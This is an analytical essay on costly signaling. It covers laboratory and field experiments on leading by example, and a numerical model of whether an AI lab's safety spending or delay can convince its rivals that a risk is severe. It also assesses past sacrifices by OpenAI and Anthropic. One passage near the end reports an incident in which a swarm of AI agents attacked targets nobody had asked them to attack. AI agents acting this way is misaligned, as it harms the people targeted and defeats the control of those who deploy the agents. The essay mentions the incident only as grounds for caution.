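Leaders whose choice the follower could see behaved much as before. They contributed 80 percent of the time when the value was 0.75, and followers copied 85 percent of their contributions. Over all pairings, including those where the vote failed, pairs in the voting sessions contributed about 1.02 units, slightly less than the 1.09 when the experimenter always showed the leader's choice. A fundraiser who can decide for the donors would therefore do well to have informed donors give first and to announce their gifts. The only new evidence comes from the 48 students in the voting sessions, because the sessions in which the experimenter decided are the ones Potters and colleagues used in 2007.

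### How far the result extends

The Nottingham experiment tests whether followers interpret a leader's choice correctly and whether leaders foresee this. It doesn't really test whether the cost of contributing deters bluffing. A leader whose project is worth 0 gains nothing from the follower's contribution, so she would have no reason to mislead him even if doing so were free. In the earlier example with values of 0.25 and 1.5, only the cost of contributing kept a leader with bad news from bluffing. Most cases in which one would doubt a leader's sincerity resemble that example.

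The experimenter also told the leader the exact value and told the follower that she knew it. If both players could buy this information instead, only the leader would buy it at prices between 4 and 10 pence, according to the working paper's calculations. Below 4 pence, a follower who had seen a contribution would pay to find out whether the value was 0.75, in which case he could keep his unit. Above 10 pence, the leader would do better to contribute without checking and let the follower think she had checked.

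Leaders may also be wrong. *Voluntary contributions in cascades* (Boulu-Reshef and Rapoport, 2020) describes an experiment in which everybody received a private clue about whether a project would succeed, and contributions to a failed project were lost. Participants took turns predicting the outcome and choosing a contribution, in view of those who came after them. Later contributions tended to be higher when the first ones were, although the first person had only a single clue. Most leaders whose clue was wrong unintentionally misled the others. Having such a leader was associated with about twice the loss from halving the return on contributions. Followers are evidently willing to learn from a leader who knows little more than they do, so the fact that they follow her is not evidence that she is well informed.

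The experiment also differs greatly from a capital campaign or an international agreement, since it had two players, three values and students who could gain or lose a few pence in a round. The small number of sessions matters less for the main result, where the difference was large and consistent, than for the version in which both players knew the value. There, a comparison of four sessions with four others could easily miss a modest effect of reciprocity on total contributions.

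Potters and colleagues think that their game favored signaling. When the follower can see an informed leader, the game has only one equilibrium, in which the pair earns as much as possible and divides it equally. A student would therefore make the same choice whether the aim was to earn money, help the pair or be fair. Hermalin's team has none of these advantages. The game in *Leadership in Teams* also lacks them, and Meidinger and Villeval concluded there that reciprocity was what made leadership effective.

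## Telling signaling from reciprocity when experiments disagree

At Nottingham, most followers copied a leader only when they had something to learn from her. But Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership by Signaling in Teams*, found that when a follower could see the leader's effort, leadership worked more through reciprocity than through signaling. Their leader privately knew something about the team's work and could try to convince the follower in either of the ways in Hermalin's theory, by working where he could see her or by giving up money.

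Signaling and reciprocity are hard to tell apart in a team like Hermalin's. With two members and equal shares, the leader in his theory gives about 0.81θ and the follower 0.5θ, so the follower does about 0.62 units of work for each unit he sees her do. Suppose instead that the follower draws no inferences and simply reciprocates each unit of her work with 0.62 units of his own. The leader's best effort depends only on how he responds, so she again gives 0.81θ, and an observer would record the same efforts in both teams. They would differ only if the follower were told θ, because in Hermalin's team he would then give 0.5θ however hard she worked.

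### When giving up money was a truthful signal

The two versions of the study agree about payments to the follower, although they seem to differ about sacrifice. In the May 2002 version, Meidinger and Villeval report that leaders who could pay the follower did not use the payment truthfully. The December version, *Leadership in Teams*, also reports that a sacrifice was not a truthful signal when the follower received the money, but adds that it was one when the money was lost to both players.

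In Hermalin's theory, it should make no difference whether the followers receive the leader's payment or she burns it, because she loses the same amount. In the earlier example with three workers and values of 1 and 2, a payment of 4/18 was enough to deter a low-value leader from bluffing in either case.

Reciprocity could explain why the two differed in the laboratory. Suppose the followers together return one extra unit of work for each unit of money, whatever they think of the project. A low-value leader receives a third of what this work produces, so a payment of 4/18 costs her only about 2.7/18 on net. She still gains 4/18 if the followers believe her, so she bluffs. The payment would have to rise to 6/18 to deter her. If the followers returned three units of work for each unit of money, she would get everything back, and no payment could signal a high value. Burned money gives the followers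 nothing to repay, so the leader bears its full cost.

A leader may also pay a follower because she thinks he deserves more, a motive unrelated to θ. Few people have a similar reason to throw money away. Both explanations are conjectures, but one could test them by letting leaders pay followers who already know θ.

If either is right, there is an awkward trade-off, because followers may be unable to interpret the one kind of sacrifice that wastes nothing.

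### Differences between the games

Potters and colleagues attribute the disagreement about leading by example to differences between the games. Unlike theirs, the game in *Leadership in Teams* had several equilibria, none of which was efficient or gave equal payoffs. It was also more complicated and used repeated play, which leaves more room for reciprocity than changing partners every round.

When there are several equilibria, a follower has to guess which rule connects the leader's effort to the value, and an effort that is convincing under one rule may be too small under another. Unequal payoffs could also discourage leaders from signaling, since a leader in Hermalin's team does worse than her followers when she signals.

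Repeated play gives the leader a reason to contribute even when she has nothing to signal. At Nottingham, a leader whose follower knew that the value was 0.75 just broke even by contributing. If she had kept the same partner, and contributing had also raised his chance of contributing in the next round by 10 percentage points, contributing would have been worth another 3 pence to her, making it profitable.

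A single equilibrium can't fully explain the success at Nottingham. Potters and colleagues mention two experiments, on markets with cheap talk and on bargaining over prices, where the theory also predicted a single outcome but players moved towards it weakly or not at all.

A proper test would change one feature at a time, as Potters and colleagues recommended for later research. Two other experiments at least show what happens when players change partners but the game has several equilibria.

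### Signaling with several equilibria

In the experiment by Abe and colleagues, nobody appoints the leader. Each of two partners privately receives good or bad news, and the project's value depends on both pieces of news. Each can commit to high or low effort immediately, or wait to see what the other does.

One equilibrium, which they call leadership by confidence, has partners with good news commit to high effort while partners with bad news wait and copy. Let θ_M be the value when only one partner has good news, θ_L the value when neither has, and *c* the cost of each further unit of effort. Leadership by confidence is an equilibrium when

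2θ_L < *c* < θ_M.

The right-hand side makes copying worthwhile. A partner with bad news who sees the other commit knows the value is θ_M, so he gains more from extra effort than it costs him. The left-hand side rules out bluffing. If both have bad news and one commits to high effort anyway, the other copies her. She then receives 2θ_L for each unit she adds, which is less than the unit costs her.

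Unlike the Nottingham game, this one also tests whether cost deters bluffing. If θ_L is above zero, a partner with bad news wants the other to work harder, and only the cost of high effort stops her from misleading him.

The game has other equilibria, including one in which nobody leads. Participants still followed the pattern of leadership by confidence, except when they both knew the value. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, leadership became less frequent but did not vanish. Abe and colleagues attribute the leadership that remained to conditional cooperation, a willingness to cooperate if the other person does. They estimate that about a quarter of participants led in the hope of meeting a conditional cooperator. They conclude that people led mainly to signal in the original version, but that reciprocity was clearly present too.

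Komai and Grossman (2008), in *Leadership and Gender*, used groups of three whose members and roles changed every round. Each person started with $10 and could invest it or keep it. Only the leader knew whether the project was good, middling or bad, and the two followers saw her choice before making their own. The table gives earnings in dollars, first for each person who invested and then for each person who didn't.

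| Number who invest | Good project | Middling project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Two | 13 and 17 | 9 and 15 | 0 and 8 |
| One | 7 and 14 | 5 and 12 | 0 and 9 |
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Anyone who knew the project was middling would earn more by keeping the $10, whatever the others did. But a follower who sees the leader invest may not know whether the project is middling or good. If he thinks these are equally likely, he gains 50 cents on average by copying her if the other follower copies too, and loses $2 if the other doesn't. So the game has one equilibrium in which followers copy the leader and another in which nobody ever invests.

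Leaders invested in 119 of 127 good projects and 1 of 133 bad ones, so a leader's investment was strong evidence that the project was not bad. Komai and Grossman estimate that it raised a follower's chance of investing by 74 percentage points when followers didn't know whether the leader was a man or a woman, and by 67 points when they did. If nobody would invest otherwise, leading with a middling project is worthwhile only if each follower copies the leader with a probability of at least 62.5 percent. The followers' response was therefore large enough to reward leading, though not by much.

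The two experiments suggest that having several equilibria is not enough to prevent signaling when partners keep changing. They do not show whether repeated play, unequal payoffs or the complexity of the game explains Meidinger and Villeval's result. Komai and Grossman had no version with informed followers, so some of the copying in their groups may have been reciprocity.

The experiment's main finding is that women with middling projects were about 28 percentage points less likely to invest when followers would learn their gender, although followers treated male and female leaders alike. The estimate rests on only 58 decisions by women. Still, a leader who expects nobody to follow her may hold back from a worthwhile project, and followers who take her refusal as bad news about the project will be wrong.

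Abe and colleagues also report that an experiment by Komai, Grossman and Deters supported the theory that a group can do better when only its leader knows the value than when everyone does. In the Nottingham experiment, earnings were almost the same in both cases.

### Village authorities who gave first

Leaders in laboratory experiments are strangers to their followers. Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, instead studied elected leaders in 52 rural Bolivian communities, which averaged 27 households each. Each community has a president, an unpaid official who organizes collective work and deals with outsiders.

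The researchers invited about a dozen people in each community to a meeting and paid them 35 bolivianos for filling in a questionnaire and 10 for attending, a total of about $6.50, or a day's farm wage. They then asked them to contribute towards environmental education books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos a book. Each meeting split into two groups that gave in different ways. In some groups everybody gave privately, in others a randomly chosen member first announced a gift, and in others the president did. The followers always gave behind a cardboard partition, so nobody could later reproach them for what they gave.

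| Who gave first in public | Leader's average gift | Average gift of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 7.8 |
| A randomly chosen member | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| The president | 14.3 | 7.8 |

A president who gave first raised a group's total by about 9 bolivianos, or 20 percent. The standard error was 5, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. A randomly chosen leader had no measurable effect on the total. In six groups the president was away and the researchers used a different version of the experiment, but correcting for this gave similar results.

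On average, the extra money came mostly from the presidents themselves, but their example still changed what others did. Followers were 15 percentage points more likely than people in groups without a leader to give at least 10 bolivianos if the president had given that much, and 18 points less likely if the president had given less. These effects roughly cancelled out, so a visible leader helps a fundraiser only if the leader is generous.

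Followers would behave this way whether they were learning from the leader's gift or trying to match it. To separate the two explanations, Jack and Recalde let half of the participants, including every leader, inspect the books for five minutes beforehand. If followers learn from the gift, those who have seen the books should depend on it less.

With presidents, the results partly fit this prediction. When the president gave little, followers who hadn't seen the books were less likely to give 10 bolivianos than those who had. When the president gave generously, both kinds of follower were more likely to give that amount. The informed followers had already seen the books, so their response suggests that something else also influenced them, perhaps reciprocity or the president's status. With randomly chosen leaders, the differences between informed and uninformed followers were weaker and did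 not fit the theory.

This evidence is too fragile to rely on much. *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Jack and Recalde, 2013), an earlier draft about the same 52 communities, reported the reverse. In that draft, inspecting the books made followers less responsive to randomly chosen leaders, but not to presidents. The effect thus switched from one type of leader to the other between two analyses of the same experiment, and many of the differences in the published version are too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

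There may also have been little for the leader's gift to reveal. Where nobody gave first, people who had inspected the books gave the same amount on average as people who hadn't. In neighboring communities where the researchers tried out the books beforehand, most people already thought highly of them. The uninformed followers also didn't know that the leader had inspected the books. Jack and Recalde reasonably say that they may therefore have underestimated the importance of signaling. But it also means that the experiment didn't really match the theory, in which followers know that the leader has information they lack.

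The leader's identity mattered as well as the amount. Randomly chosen leaders who resembled presidents in education, wealth and similar respects had about as much influence as presidents. Followers may admire such people, which would be an effect of status, or may trust their judgment about schoolbooks, which would be a kind of learning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

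Knowing that presidents gave more in public doesn't help much either, because they may have wanted to protect their reputation or encourage others. *See No Evil* (Steiger and Zultan, 2011) reports that early movers in team experiments cooperate to encourage those who follow, which requires only that the followers reciprocate.

### Comparisons to look for in a study

A study that claims to find signaling should address most of the following points. Each includes the result that would count against the claim.

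1. Compare leaders who have good news with leaders who have bad news. If both contribute equally often when followers can see them, their contributions reveal nothing about the project, even if followers copy every one.

2. Compare uninformed followers who see the leader's choice with uninformed followers who don't. If contributions are no higher when they see it, her example has no effect on the total. If her contributions and theirs rise and fall together even when they can't see her, something else is affecting both, such as the wealth of the community.

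3. Repeat this comparison with informed followers, and subtract the second effect from the first. At Nottingham, the increase of 40 units with uninformed followers and the fall of 6 with informed ones give a difference of 46. A difference near zero would point to reciprocity or a similar motive. The subtraction is only approximate, because it assumes that reciprocity is equally strong in both cases. A follower who knows that the leader lost money by contributing may feel more grateful than one who suspects that she profited from it.

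4. Check that the information matters to the people who receive it. If informed and uninformed people give the same amounts when there is no leader, as they did in Bolivia, the information may be too weak to reveal whether followers learn from her.

5. Make sure that followers know the leader is informed, and ask some of them to estimate the project's value after seeing her choice, with a reward for accuracy. If they contribute more but their estimates don't change, they are copying her for another reason.

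6. Give leaders with bad news something to gain from bluffing, and let some of them send a free message instead of contributing. If leaders with bad news don't mislead anyone even when it costs them nothing, the study can't show that the cost of contributing keeps them honest.

7. Compare changing partners with fixed ones. If leaders contribute only when they will meet the same follower again, and stop as the last round approaches, they are probably hoping for favors in return.

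8. If the leader signals by giving up money, vary whether the followers receive it. When they work harder after receiving money but ignore an equal loss, they are responding to the gift.

9. Let chance decide who leads and who is informed. In *Leadership and the effective choice of information regime* (2017), the leader chooses whether to restrict what followers know. That is a useful way to study secrecy, but followers may draw conclusions from the choice itself, and leaders who withhold information may differ from those who share it. A comparison between groups that chose openness and groups that chose secrecy would mix these effects with the effect of the information.

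10. Count independent groups rather than individual decisions. With three sessions on each side instead of Nottingham's four, the chance that a perfect separation arises by accident rises from 1 in 70 to 1 in 20, and with two it is 1 in 6, however many decisions each session contains. The study should also test the difference in point 3 directly. It is a mistake to infer signaling merely because the leader's example had a statistically significant effect on uninformed followers and an insignificant one on informed followers, since the two effects may be almost the same size.

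## Working out whether a costly safety investment would convince rival AI developers

Suppose an AI company finds signs that the next generation of models could do serious harm, whichever company builds them. It spends heavily on safety and delays its next model. Its competitors, who haven't seen the evidence, may conclude that the company knows of a danger, or they may think it is just cautious or behind schedule.

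We can apply the theory by treating safety effort as the contribution, the seriousness of the shared risk as the leader's private knowledge, and a competing developer as the follower. The leader is the developer that acts first, even if another developer has better models.

### Two labs and one shared risk

Let two labs each decide how much effort to put into safety, counting any delay as part of that effort. Each earns

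payoff = *b*θ × (own effort + rival's effort) + *g* × (rival's effort − own effort) − (own effort)²/2.

Here θ is the seriousness of the risk, which determines how much good a unit of safety effort does, and *b* is the share of that good each lab receives. The new term, *g*, is the market advantage a lab gains for each unit by which its rival outspends it on safety.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Let *b* be 1/2, and let θ be 1 if the risk is mild and 2 if it is severe. When *g* is 0, the labs face the same problem as a two-person team in Hermalin's theory. If both know θ, each chooses an effort of θ/2 − *g*, or zero if that is negative. Their combined payoff would be highest if each chose an effort of θ, because one lab's market gain is the other's loss.

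Suppose *g* = 0.2 and the leader knows the risk is mild. If its rival wrongly believes the risk is severe, the rival's effort rises by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8. Each unit of that effort is worth 0.7 to the leader, 0.5 from reducing the shared risk and 0.2 from slowing a competitor, so the leader gains 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. To be believed, the leader has to raise its own effort from 0.3 to some amount *x*, at a net loss of (*x* − 0.3)²/2. The loss equals the gain when *x* = 0.3 + √0.7, or about 1.14.

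A rival should therefore not be convinced by an investment below 1.14, even though a lab facing a severe risk would invest only 0.80 if everyone knew about the risk. A leader that knows of a severe risk is willing to invest 1.14, because it loses about 0.06 from the extra effort and gains 0.60 from the rival's response.

| Market advantage (*g*) | Rival's effort if it thinks the risk is mild | Rival's effort if convinced the risk is severe | Least effort by the leader that is believable |
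|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing to gain by signaling |

(The third column also gives the leader's own effort if a severe risk were public.)

Competition lowers all these efforts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Armstrong and colleagues had already shown in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. But the believable effort falls more slowly than the rest. It is 21 percent above the public level when *g* is 0, 42 percent above it at 0.2 and more than double it at 0.6. Under competition, being believed takes relatively more effort because a bluffing lab gains a market advantage as well as a safer world.

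An observer therefore can't judge a safety investment by its size alone. An effort of 1 would convince a rival at *g* = 0.6 but not at 0.2, where a lab with a mild risk would be willing to copy it. The number of rivals matters too, as team size does in Hermalin's theory. If *g* is 0 and four rivals would all respond, the smallest effort they would believe rises from 1.21 to 1.91.

A rival may do little even when it is fully convinced that the risk is severe. At *g* = 0.6 it gives 0.40 units of safety effort, less than half of what the leader gives and a fifth of the 2 that would be best for the pair. At *g* = 1 it gives nothing, because each unit would lose it as much in the market as it gained in safety.

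The leader's restraint could also do harm. The illustration rules this out by assuming that any lab's safety effort helps both. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of restraint between countries, includes a calibration in which the follower keeps racing. In that calibration, two precautions, one of them a monthly ceiling on risk, reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the chance of one somewhere in the world.

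### When the assumptions fail

At *g* = 0.2, a leader that knows of a severe risk would give as much as about 1.90 rather than let its rival think the risk is mild. If a complication raises the amount needed above 1.14 but keeps it below 1.90, the leader just has to give more to be believed. If the amount needed exceeds 1.90, the leader would not give it, and separation breaks down. The calculations below change only the lab that might bluff.

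A lab can profit from its rivals' restraint even when the risk is low. The illustration accounts for this with *g*, which is the same for both kinds of leader. But a lab that knows the risk is mild may gain more, because it expects to benefit from its market position for longer. If each unit of the rival's effort is worth an extra 0.6 to that lab, the smallest effort that rivals would believe rises to 1.44, and safety work still separates the two kinds. Spending money on something with no safety value would not separate them, because the lab facing mild risk would pay up to 0.65 to be believed, while the lab facing severe risk would pay only 0.60.

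Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same flaw when they ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government gains more than a restrained one if its adversaries decide against a preventive attack, because it can exploit its AI afterwards. It would therefore be willing to lose any sum that a restrained government would.

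A lab that has fallen behind gives up less by pausing. If its own safety effort took away none of its market advantage, it would bluff with an effort of up to 1.34. Rivals that can see it is behind should ask for more effort from it. If they can't see this, every leader has to make an effort of 1.34, which is a higher requirement but still separates honest leaders from bluffers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two competing countries, also gives the frontrunner and the laggard separate thresholds for how harmful a loss of control over AI must be before each prefers to pause, provided the other pauses too.

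A lagging lab, however, may find it hard to slow down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Safety work can also sell products, for instance to business customers who want a reliable model. If each unit of effort brings in 0.4 of extra revenue, the smallest effort that rivals would believe rises by the same 0.4, to 1.54. Separation fails once rivals suspect a commercial return of more than about 0.76 per unit, because a lab facing a mild risk would then put in more effort than the alarmed leader was willing to. The leader would do better to choose safety measures that customers don't value, or a delay that they dislike.

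A danger may be specific to the leader's models, perhaps because of how it trained them. The leader's effort can then reveal exactly what the leader knows while the rival learns little about its own risk. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the danger affects only the leader's models, in which case the rival's own risk is mild. The rival then raises its effort from 0.3 to 0.55 instead of 0.8. Separation still holds, but the rival has less reason to act on what it has learned.

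The same happens if the rival has its own evidence and doubts that the leader's is better. If it weights the leader's estimate of 2 and its own estimate of 1 equally, it again gives 0.55, because it understands the signal but partly disagrees with it. With several rivals, good private evidence can also lead to the trap that Kyriazis and Lou describe, in which each rival would join in but fears that the others won't.

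Separation fails if rivals can't see the effort. They can see that a launch date has passed, but they usually can't count the people working on safety or tell what those people do. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard a signal would be to send without performing the act it is supposed to represent. By this standard, a published safety budget is a poor signal, since a lab can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

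A lab can also undo a visible sacrifice, for example by postponing a release but continuing to develop the model in private. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can race ahead or keep pace with progress in safety. A safe pace is harder to maintain if the firms' internal capabilities become visible only after a lag, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the two-lab illustration, a bluffer that could recover half of its loss would be willing to make an effort of up to 1.48. If it could recover nearly three quarters, no effort that the alarmed leader was willing to make would deter it.

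### Sinking costs and tying hands

A leader could deal with this last problem by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking a promise. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), the standard treatment of such promises in international relations, describes two ways a government can get others to take its threats or commitments seriously. It can sink costs, which means doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to be penalized only if it fails to follow through, typically by voters at home. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although the ability to do so makes war more likely.

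In the two-lab illustration, an honest leader can lose less by tying its hands than by wasting money. At *g* = 0.2, a leader that signals by wasting money has to waste at least 0.35, the amount a bluffer would gain. Suppose it instead promises a safety effort of 1.14, with a penalty of at least 0.35 for doing less. A leader facing a severe risk keeps the promise, so it avoids the penalty and loses only 0.06.

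Promising an effort of 0.80 would not convince rivals, however large the penalty for breaking the promise, because a lab facing a mild risk would gain by making that promise and keeping it. So tying its hands stops a lab from taking back its effort, but it doesn't reduce the effort rivals should require.

Patell and Guest doubt that any ordinary penalty would bind a country whose AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. Such a country might no longer care what other governments thought of it, and a sum that is large today might be trivial after rapid economic growth. They also point out that leaders can be replaced or change their minds. Both doubts apply to a lab's promise to hold back just when a breakthrough would be most valuable.

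Another difference is that Fearon's governments want to show what they intend to do, while the leader here wants to show that something is true about the world. A binding promise can prove that a lab sincerely intends to slow down even if its fears are mistaken.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two types differ in two respects. The sender incurs sunk costs early, whatever it does later, while the cost of tied hands comes later and depends on what the sender does. That leaves two other combinations. Installment costs come later but are unavoidable, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs come early, but the sender can offset them by following through, as when a government builds bomb shelters that will make any war it has to fight less costly.

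Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. The cost of the threat was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. With sunk costs, installments and tied hands, the threat was no more credible at a cost of 2 than at 0, but much more credible at 10. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low. The respondents were judging whether a country would carry out a threat, so the result is only weak evidence about whether they would infer a hidden danger. But it suggests that people tend to discount a small sacrifice.

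*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to apply these four types to AI. The table gives some of its examples.

| Type of cost | Example in AI |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips |
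| Reducible costs | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

The scheme helps to work out when a lab pays and whether it can avoid paying, but it doesn't establish whether the cost would deter a lab facing a mild risk, which separation requires. A testing facility may be a large sunk cost and still be a sensible investment for any lab that sells to cautious customers. Rivals learn even less about what a particular lab knows from licensing requirements, another of CSET's examples of sunk costs, if every lab has to meet them.

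CSET defines costly signals in general as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This describes tied-hands signals well, but a sunk cost is the same whether or not the sender backs down. The definition is better suited to signalling intentions than to a lab's attempt to reveal a risk.

### Copying a pause without learning about the risk

A rival that slows down after the leader does may not have learned anything about the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that both know the risk from the start. Each firm develops its technology until it decides to stop for good, and the more advanced technology determines the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops alone therefore loses ground to its rival without removing the danger.

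Suppose another month of development would increase a firm's profits by 3 percent but carry a 4 percent chance of disaster. The firm prefers to stop if its rival has already stopped, but stopping achieves little if the rival is certain to continue. Fudenberg and Koh show that when each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither develops the technology beyond the point where the percentage increase in profits equals the chance of disaster, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will too.

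One firm's pause can cause another to pause even if neither has private information about the risk. This resembles the problem with informed followers at Nottingham, except that the motive here is a shared interest in stopping together rather than gratitude or fairness.

The same model shows why a pause might fail to spread between firms that agree about the danger. If news of a stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms also keep racing until disaster strikes if each thinks it too likely that the other would not stop under any circumstances.

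Faster news doesn't always help either. At intermediate levels of trust, it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first, because a firm loses less by waiting when confirmation will arrive quickly. A leader that wants its rivals to pause may therefore need to convince them that it has stopped, which is different from convincing them that the risk is severe.

### Showing the evidence instead

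As in Hermalin's team, a leader that could prove what it knows would not need to put in extra effort to be believed. At *g* = 0.2, its effort would fall from 1.14 to 0.80 and it would be about 0.06 better off, but the two labs' combined effort would fall from 1.94 to 1.60.

The bigger advantage of proof is that rivals don't have to work out the leader's motives. To interpret a costly effort, they need to know how much the leader stands to gain from their restraint, how far behind it is, what its safety work earns and whether it can undo the sacrifice. A reproducible demonstration that a model can do something dangerous is convincing regardless of these factors. It also lets rivals check whether their own models have the same problem.

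An outside audit could establish either that there is a danger or that a lab is really holding back. A single convincing test result might be enough to establish a danger, but showing that a lab is holding back is much harder. Patell and Guest explain that adversaries would have to verify claims about the AI systems they know of and rule out the existence of others. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, a verified pause between countries might involve each side declaring its computing power, inspectors counting chips and auditing data centers, and training taking place only in audited facilities.

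A lab with good evidence may still have reasons to keep it private. Publishing the details could help people misuse a model, and CSET warns more generally that transparency can conflict with security. The evidence may also consist mainly of the judgment of the lab's researchers, which no auditor can certify. In those cases, a sacrifice can give rivals evidence that disclosure can't.

Disclosure has another drawback, which Ding (2026) models in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In the model, a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability can publish a warning, which helps defenders protect themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. Nobody doubts the danger, but such findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival can also infer that the lab has probably moved ahead and may speed up its own research to catch up.

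In Ding's numerical example, a lab with evidence of danger has a 70 percent chance of being advanced. The confirmed danger makes accelerating less attractive to the rival, but the rival still gains from it if it thinks this chance is above 60 percent. The rival would therefore always accelerate if labs had to publish every finding. When publication is voluntary, advanced labs publish less often than other labs because they lose more when a rival chases them. If a lab gains 4 units from reporting, and being chased loses an advanced lab 3 units and any other lab 1, advanced labs publish 18 percent of their findings and the others 28 percent.

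As a result, a lab that publishes a warning has exactly a 60 percent chance of being advanced. At that probability, the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating, and it accelerates after 61 percent of warnings. The model gives observers a reason not to be reassured by silence, especially from a lab that is ahead.

Ding also shows that voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall if the lab's only reward for them is a lower risk of that accident. Such a lab would publish a warning only if the protection outweighed the added danger from rivals trying to catch up. If the lab also receives subsidies or good publicity for its warnings, it may publish them even when their net effect is harmful.

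A costly pause can suggest progress in the same way. Suppose the leader's effort convinces the rival in the two-lab illustration both that the risk is severe and that the leader is close to a breakthrough. If the belief about the breakthrough raises the market advantage at stake for the rival from 0.2 to 0.6, the rival's effort rises from 0.3 to only 0.4. It would have risen to 0.8 if the advantage had stayed at 0.2. If the advantage rises to 0.7, the effects of the two beliefs cancel out, and an observer would see no response even though the rival was convinced of both.

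*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to deploy a dangerous military technology. When the states learn about each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. A rival's reaction to a warning therefore depends partly on whether it still thinks it can catch up.

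Labs can avoid some of the competitive reaction by reporting to defenders in confidence. In Ding's example, adding a confidential channel reduces acceleration after a public warning from 61 to 8 percent, even though the channel reaches fewer defenders. As a result, the chance of an accident falls more than six times as much as it does with public warnings alone. But rivals can't learn about the danger from a report they never see, so confidential reporting can't replace a signal meant to change what rivals believe.

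An auditor with access to several labs might do better by publicly confirming that at least one of them had found a serious danger, without naming the lab or describing how to reproduce the result. Rivals would learn about the risk and have less reason to think that any particular competitor had pulled ahead.

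## Judging safety sacrifices that AI developers have made

To judge a safety sacrifice that an AI developer has made, an observer needs to know what the developer knew that its rivals didn't, what it gave up, and whether rivals could see the sacrifice. The observer also needs to know whether a developer that thought the risk was low would have done the same, and whether anyone followed the example.

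### Three earlier cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought this was useful practice for handling more dangerous models later, and others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so it lost little revenue by waiting. Rivals also didn't have to infer what OpenAI knew from its decision, since they could train similar models themselves, and two young researchers published one of the same size in August.

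Anthropic probably gave up more in 2022. It had a first version of its model Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT but chose not to launch it, and later said it hadn't wanted to speed up an AI race. A skeptic could reply that a young company might not have had a hit anyway. Rivals couldn't see the sacrifice at the time, however large it was, so they couldn't learn from it.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Outsiders couldn't check how much the team received, and OpenAI faced no set penalty for breaking the promise. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources,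 that it never received the promised share. A rival that took the pledge as proof that OpenAI was alarmed would have been relying on a sacrifice that OpenAI apparently never made in full.

### What Anthropic's delay could reveal

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced measures that look more expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes them as demonstrating the company's belief in rules he wants governments to adopt. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

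Amodei wrote that the delay happened because Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and better protection against theft than the company had at the time. Amodei added that the delay was not due to any incident or credible concern that one had occurred.

If he is right, rivals can't learn about a hidden accident from the delay. A company that would have delayed whatever its tests had found is like the leaders who pool, so rivals can infer from its delay that it is cautious, but not what it has seen.

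The delay may still convey Anthropic's judgment that its security and its models' reliability were not good enough for the next generation of models. Anthropic knows more about both than outsiders do. But the judgment is mainly about Anthropic, so a rival that trusts its own security could accept it and still see no reason to slow down.

Amodei had already made two of his broader reasons for worry public in an earlier essay from September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Rivals could weigh both reasons without inferring anything from Anthropic's behavior.

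A denial is easy to write, so rivals might suspect that a company with something to hide would write the same. In the two-developer model, however, a leader wants its rivals to think the risk is severe, and hinting at an alarming discovery would have served that purpose better. On the other hand, the denial suits a company that wants to reassure customers and shareholders. The main reason to believe it is that outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could expose a lie.

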